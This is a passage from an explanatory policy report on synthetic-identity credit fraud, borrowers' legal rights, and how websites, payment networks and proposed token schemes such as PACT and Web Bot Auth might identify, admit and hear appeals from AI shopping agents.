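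Asking for more evidence works best when the second check relies on different facts from the first. Suppose the lender sends all 13,950 flagged applicants to a second check, which 90 percent of the synthetic ones fail. If only 5 percent of the honest ones fail, the lender refuses 3,600 synthetic and about 500 honest applicants, so 88 percent of its refusals are correct. But if the second check looks for the same kind of records as the first, half of the honest applicants might fail it too. The lender would then refuse nearly 5,000 honest people, and only 42 percent of its refusals would be correct.

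### Who looks like a synthetic borrower

The Federal Reserve warns that judging applicants only by the length of their credit history could disadvantage immigrants and people who were recently poor or in prison. A 40-year-old former prisoner may have a six-month-old file because he had no earlier chance to borrow. Young adults also have short files. A check that compares the file's length with the applicant's age should not flag them, but one that looks for property or vehicle records may.

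Looking for several signs at once helps less when one honest circumstance produces many of them. Consider a 38-year-old nurse who moved to the United States last year, uses a secured credit card and shares an apartment near an international airport with three relatives, who also apply for credit. She matches six of the eight common characteristics on the Federal Reserve's list:

- an address near a large airport
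- a credit file that is too short for her profile
- an address that other applicants share
- a Social Security number issued after 2011
- a secured line of credit
- an internet address that several accounts share

Her recent arrival explains most of these, so counting them as six independent signs would greatly overstate the evidence against her.

A low average error rate can hide this concentration. Suppose 5 percent of honest applicants have thin files, and the detector flags 15 percent of them. If it flags 0.26 percent of the other honest applicants, its overall error rate is only 1 percent, but an honest person with a thin file is 57 times as likely to be flagged as other honest applicants. The group at risk is not always obvious in advance. For example, models trained on the Bank Account Fraud dataset flagged honest people over 50 more often than younger ones.

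### The real holder of the number

Because Sam borrowed under the child's Social Security number first, the child looks like the impostor, perhaps when applying for a car or student loan at 18.

The holder generally does not owe Sam's debts, but has to prove that someone else created Sam. This takes longer if the fraudster built up the file over several years or left a large unpaid debt, and the holder may have to pay a lawyer. According to the Federal Reserve, the damage can also extend beyond credit to rejected tax returns, denied disability benefits and errors in health records.

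Making it easier to report identity theft helps these victims, but it can also help fraudsters. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission stopped requiring a police report for identity theft claims. Experts told the Federal Reserve that this may have contributed to a rise in disputes, some of them from fraudsters trying to clear an invented person's debts.

### What the law gives a refused borrower

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, an American lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or explain how to request them. It can't just say the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's sample form includes reasons such as "no credit file" and "unable to verify residence", which could apply to either Sam or the nurse.

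The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds rights over the records themselves. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute its contents. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. Identity theft victims who supply the required proof can have the bureau block fraudulent entries within four business days.

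These rights help the real holder of a misused number more than they help the nurse. The holder can dispute accounts that Sam opened, but the nurse's file has no error to correct. She needs a lender that will accept other evidence, such as her employment contract or a credit history from abroad.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by race, national origin, age and several other characteristics. It does not protect former prisoners as a group, and it lets lenders count youth against an applicant in a statistically sound scoring system. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a consumer advocacy group's analysis, explains that disparate impact covers neutral practices that adversely affect a protected group. A rule against short credit files could qualify, because it applies to everyone but excludes many immigrants.

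Federal protection against disparate impact in lending has recently weakened. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since July 21, the agency now holds that the act does not cover disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not agree. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* adds that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. An immigrant excluded by a short-file rule may therefore have a stronger claim against a mortgage lender than against a card issuer. The new rule does not remove the lender's duty to give reasons.

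### Agents without the right papers

Small developers and people who run their own agents are likely to be in the nurse's position. A startup has a new domain and few customers, much like a fraudster who registered yesterday. A hobbyist who runs an open-source agent at home has no hosting company to vouch for it. Someone in a country whose identity documents a website doesn't accept may be unable to get a credential, even if their agent is honest. These people would also face the poor treatment that newcomers get in Friedman and Resnick's model, but a seller that requires a credential may refuse to deal with them at all.

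Chan and colleagues recognized in 2024 that mandatory IDs could exclude people who run their own agents or force them to use a hosting company. They suggested a service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the creation of website security certificates. This would make IDs easy to get, but an ID that anyone can get is weak evidence of honesty. *PACT* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, similarly complains that Let's Encrypt ended the use of certificates as a sign of trustworthiness.

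Operators can also suffer the equivalent of a misused Social Security number. If a thief uses an operator's key to send spam, the evidence will point to the operator. Chan and colleagues worry that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and that anyone who can see an ID also be able to see whether it has been compromised.

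### Who decides which agents may enter

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows why an honest agent might hide its identity. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity then released a browser, Comet, with an assistant that could shop through a customer's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws.

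Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. It also raised security concerns and said the assistant might not choose the best product or price. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and upselling. A district court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, but a federal appeals court overturned it on August 4.

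Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The appeals court therefore concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws.

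The ruling may not protect an agent that contacts a store directly from its maker's servers, and Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service. The ruling also does not require any store to admit agents. However, it shows a difficulty for fraud detection. Concealment normally suggests dishonesty, but an agent that competes with a store's own business may have to choose between hiding and being shut out.

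#### Bots on the open web

Websites have good reasons to want more control. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites a report from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, that bots account for about 35 percent of its traffic. Web Bot Auth, the signature scheme for automated visitors, would help websites tell a known bot from an impostor.

EFF, a digital rights group, accepts in *Free and Open Web Under Attack* (2026) that bots can overload websites but opposes standards that identify each bot cryptographically. It argues that websites would use these standards to exclude competitors, critics and anyone who has not paid. Researchers, archivists, startups and people with disabilities who rely on automated tools could lose access to otherwise public pages.

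Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and helped develop these standards, thinks each website should choose which bots to admit. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni present the company as a neutral intermediary, emphasize that anyone can implement the standards, and argue that a store that blocks an agent may be blocking a paying customer. That argument gives stores a reason to admit shopping agents, but it does little for an archivist who buys nothing. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking bots and charging them, so it benefits when websites make these choices.

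The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of the group writing the standard, commits the group to considering the openness of the web and avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". An open standard can prevent one company from controlling how bots sign their requests, but thousands of websites could still accept signatures only from the same few companies.

#### Visa's list

Payment networks can also control access, as Visa does with the list of admitted agents behind its Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa argues that merchants need such a system because bot detection can mistakenly block legitimate purchases. The list could prevent many false alarms for approved agents.

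An unapproved agent gets no such benefit and may not know how to qualify. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that at the October 2025 launch, Visa did not disclose its detailed approval criteria, whether it charged a fee, how long approval took or how many agents it had approved. VentureBeat raises the possibility that the process would favor large technology companies or exclude competitors. That possibility is a reason to publish the criteria, but it isn't evidence that Visa has treated anyone unfairly.

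#### How an optional token becomes necessary

In June 2026 Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a plan for websites to vouch for visitors anonymously. The tokens would be optional, but rud.is predicts a "ratchet effect" in which, as more people adopt them, websites become more suspicious of visitors who don't.

The same arithmetic as in lending supports this prediction. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website, 950 are honest and 50 are false, and none of the false ones has a token.

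| Honest agents with a token | Honest agents without one | Chance that an agent without a token is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 6% |
| 50% | 475 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 72% |

An honest agent without a token behaves the same in every row, but it looks far more suspicious in the last row. This can happen even if every website acts fairly. If fraudsters obtained tokens too, the difference would be smaller, but the tokens would also be less useful.

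Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) proposes that visitors without a token could still use existing methods, such as solving a puzzle or creating an account. But it acknowledges that AI now solves these puzzles better than people do, which makes them a doubtful long-term alternative. Mozilla hopes to avoid a few dominant gatekeepers by letting any website issue tokens and letting each recipient decide which issuers to trust. However, rud.is points out that the announcement did not settle who could become an issuer, and recommends having many independent issuers and not penalizing visitors without tokens.

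### What linked agents reveal about people

A graph that links agents also links their principals' activities, and one order that includes a name can identify the person behind all the linked agents. Flanagan warns that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could allow this tracking even if the agent never identifies its user. Chan and colleagues note that activity times in an incident report could help identify someone, and that a hacker or government might obtain a hosting company's list of users. Advertisers and political groups could also record an agent's ID, learn its user's preferences from repeated encounters, and try to influence what the agent buys or recommends.

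Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential show a business only the facts it needs, for example that she is over 18 but not her date of birth. But an ordinary credential may carry the same signature each time, so two businesses could still tell that they had seen the same credential. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by showing that a valid signature exists without revealing it.

Rescorla and Barnes describe how bots could use such proofs. For a ticket-buying agent, the process would be:

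1. **Registration.** An organization called an anchor checks that the agent's operator meets its policy, such as owning a domain or a registered company, and signs an endorsement.
2. **Proof.** The agent proves to the ticket seller that it has an endorsement from a particular anchor, without showing which of the anchor's clients it is. An optional version hides the anchor too. The proof includes a code specific to that seller and period, so the seller can detect a second attempt to use the same endorsement.
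3. **Limited use.** The seller issues an anonymous credential with a usage limit. The agent can use it repeatedly, but the seller can't connect the visits.

The design is an early draft and has not had a thorough security review. If its anchors accepted only registered companies or charged a high fee, they could also become another barrier for small developers. PACT uses a similar process and would let an agent carry its user's credentials.

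The same privacy protections would limit a fraud investigation.

| What the seller wants to know | Can the credential tell it? |
|---|---|
| Did an accepted anchor check the operator? | Yes |
| Has the agent used up its limit? | Yes |
| Did the same agent come last week? | No |
| Which agent tried 500 stolen passwords? | No |
| Which other sellers did the agent cheat? | No |

The seller could still look at network addresses or payments, but the credential would not help it build an identity graph. Rescorla and Barnes warn that one bot could obtain several credentials if registration were cheap, and that patterns of misuse would be harder to notice. Sellers also could not use these credentials to keep a list of banned agents.

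Under PACT, a business would not know which of its accepted issuers had vouched for a visitor, so it would have to give everyone the same initial limit. Mozilla expects the business to set that limit for the weakest issuer, which means that even honest users with strong endorsements would start with a low one. Mozilla suggests using encrypted reports to calculate how much abuse comes from each issuer's users. This could expose a careless issuer but would not identify individual users, including fraudsters.

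If a trusted intermediary held principals' names for use in legal action, victims would have someone to pursue, but criminals and governments might want the list. A system that never collects names protects honest principals better but leaves defrauded customers with less recourse.

### Appeals for agents

Agent registries and reputation services could copy several rights from credit reporting. American law does not generally require a website to explain why it turned away a shopping agent, so companies would have to grant these rights voluntarily unless lawmakers required it.

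| Right in credit reporting | How it could help an agent's operator | How a fraudster could exploit it, or what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for refusal | The operator can fix an expired certificate | A fraudster learns what to change |
| The source and a copy of the record | The operator can find a false rating or link | The record may expose other people's agents |
| A free dispute with a deadline | The service has to correct its mistakes | One party can file disputes for fifty agents |
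| A fast block on fraudulent entries | A theft victim can restore a key's good name | A fraudster can claim that someone stole the key |

A service could limit the detail in its reasons. Telling an operator that a payment account linked its agent to another customer is more useful than a bare "no" from the Social Security Administration. The operator does not need to know the other customer's name or how heavily the service weighted the link.

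Deadlines for resolving disputes also need care, because fraudsters flood banks with disputes, hoping to clear synthetic borrowers' records. A service could limit how many disputes each principal can have open. If the service missed a deadline, it could give the agent a low spending limit until it finished its review, rather than restoring full trust or continuing to refuse all orders.

Lenders can afford human review. If all 13,950 flagged applicants in the earlier example appealed and each review took 20 minutes, the lender would need 4,650 hours, or about $230,000 at $50 an hour. The 4,000 synthetic applicants among them could cost the lender $60 million at Auriemma's average loss. The same review would cost about $17 per agent, which is too much for a service that sells data for less than a cent.

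The legal timetable for credit disputes would be too slow for a concert that sells out in ten minutes. A rejected fan needs another way to buy before the sale ends, such as completing the order themselves in a browser. The appeal could continue after the sale, so that the same mistake does not affect the next one.

Anonymous credentials make appeals harder. Under PACT, a service could reduce a visitor's access after suspicious behavior without being able to look up that visitor's history, so it would have no personal file to send the visitor or correct. If many websites used the same service, one wrong penalty could affect the visitor at all of them. To contest it, the visitor might have to supply records of past visits and give up the privacy that the credential was supposed to protect.
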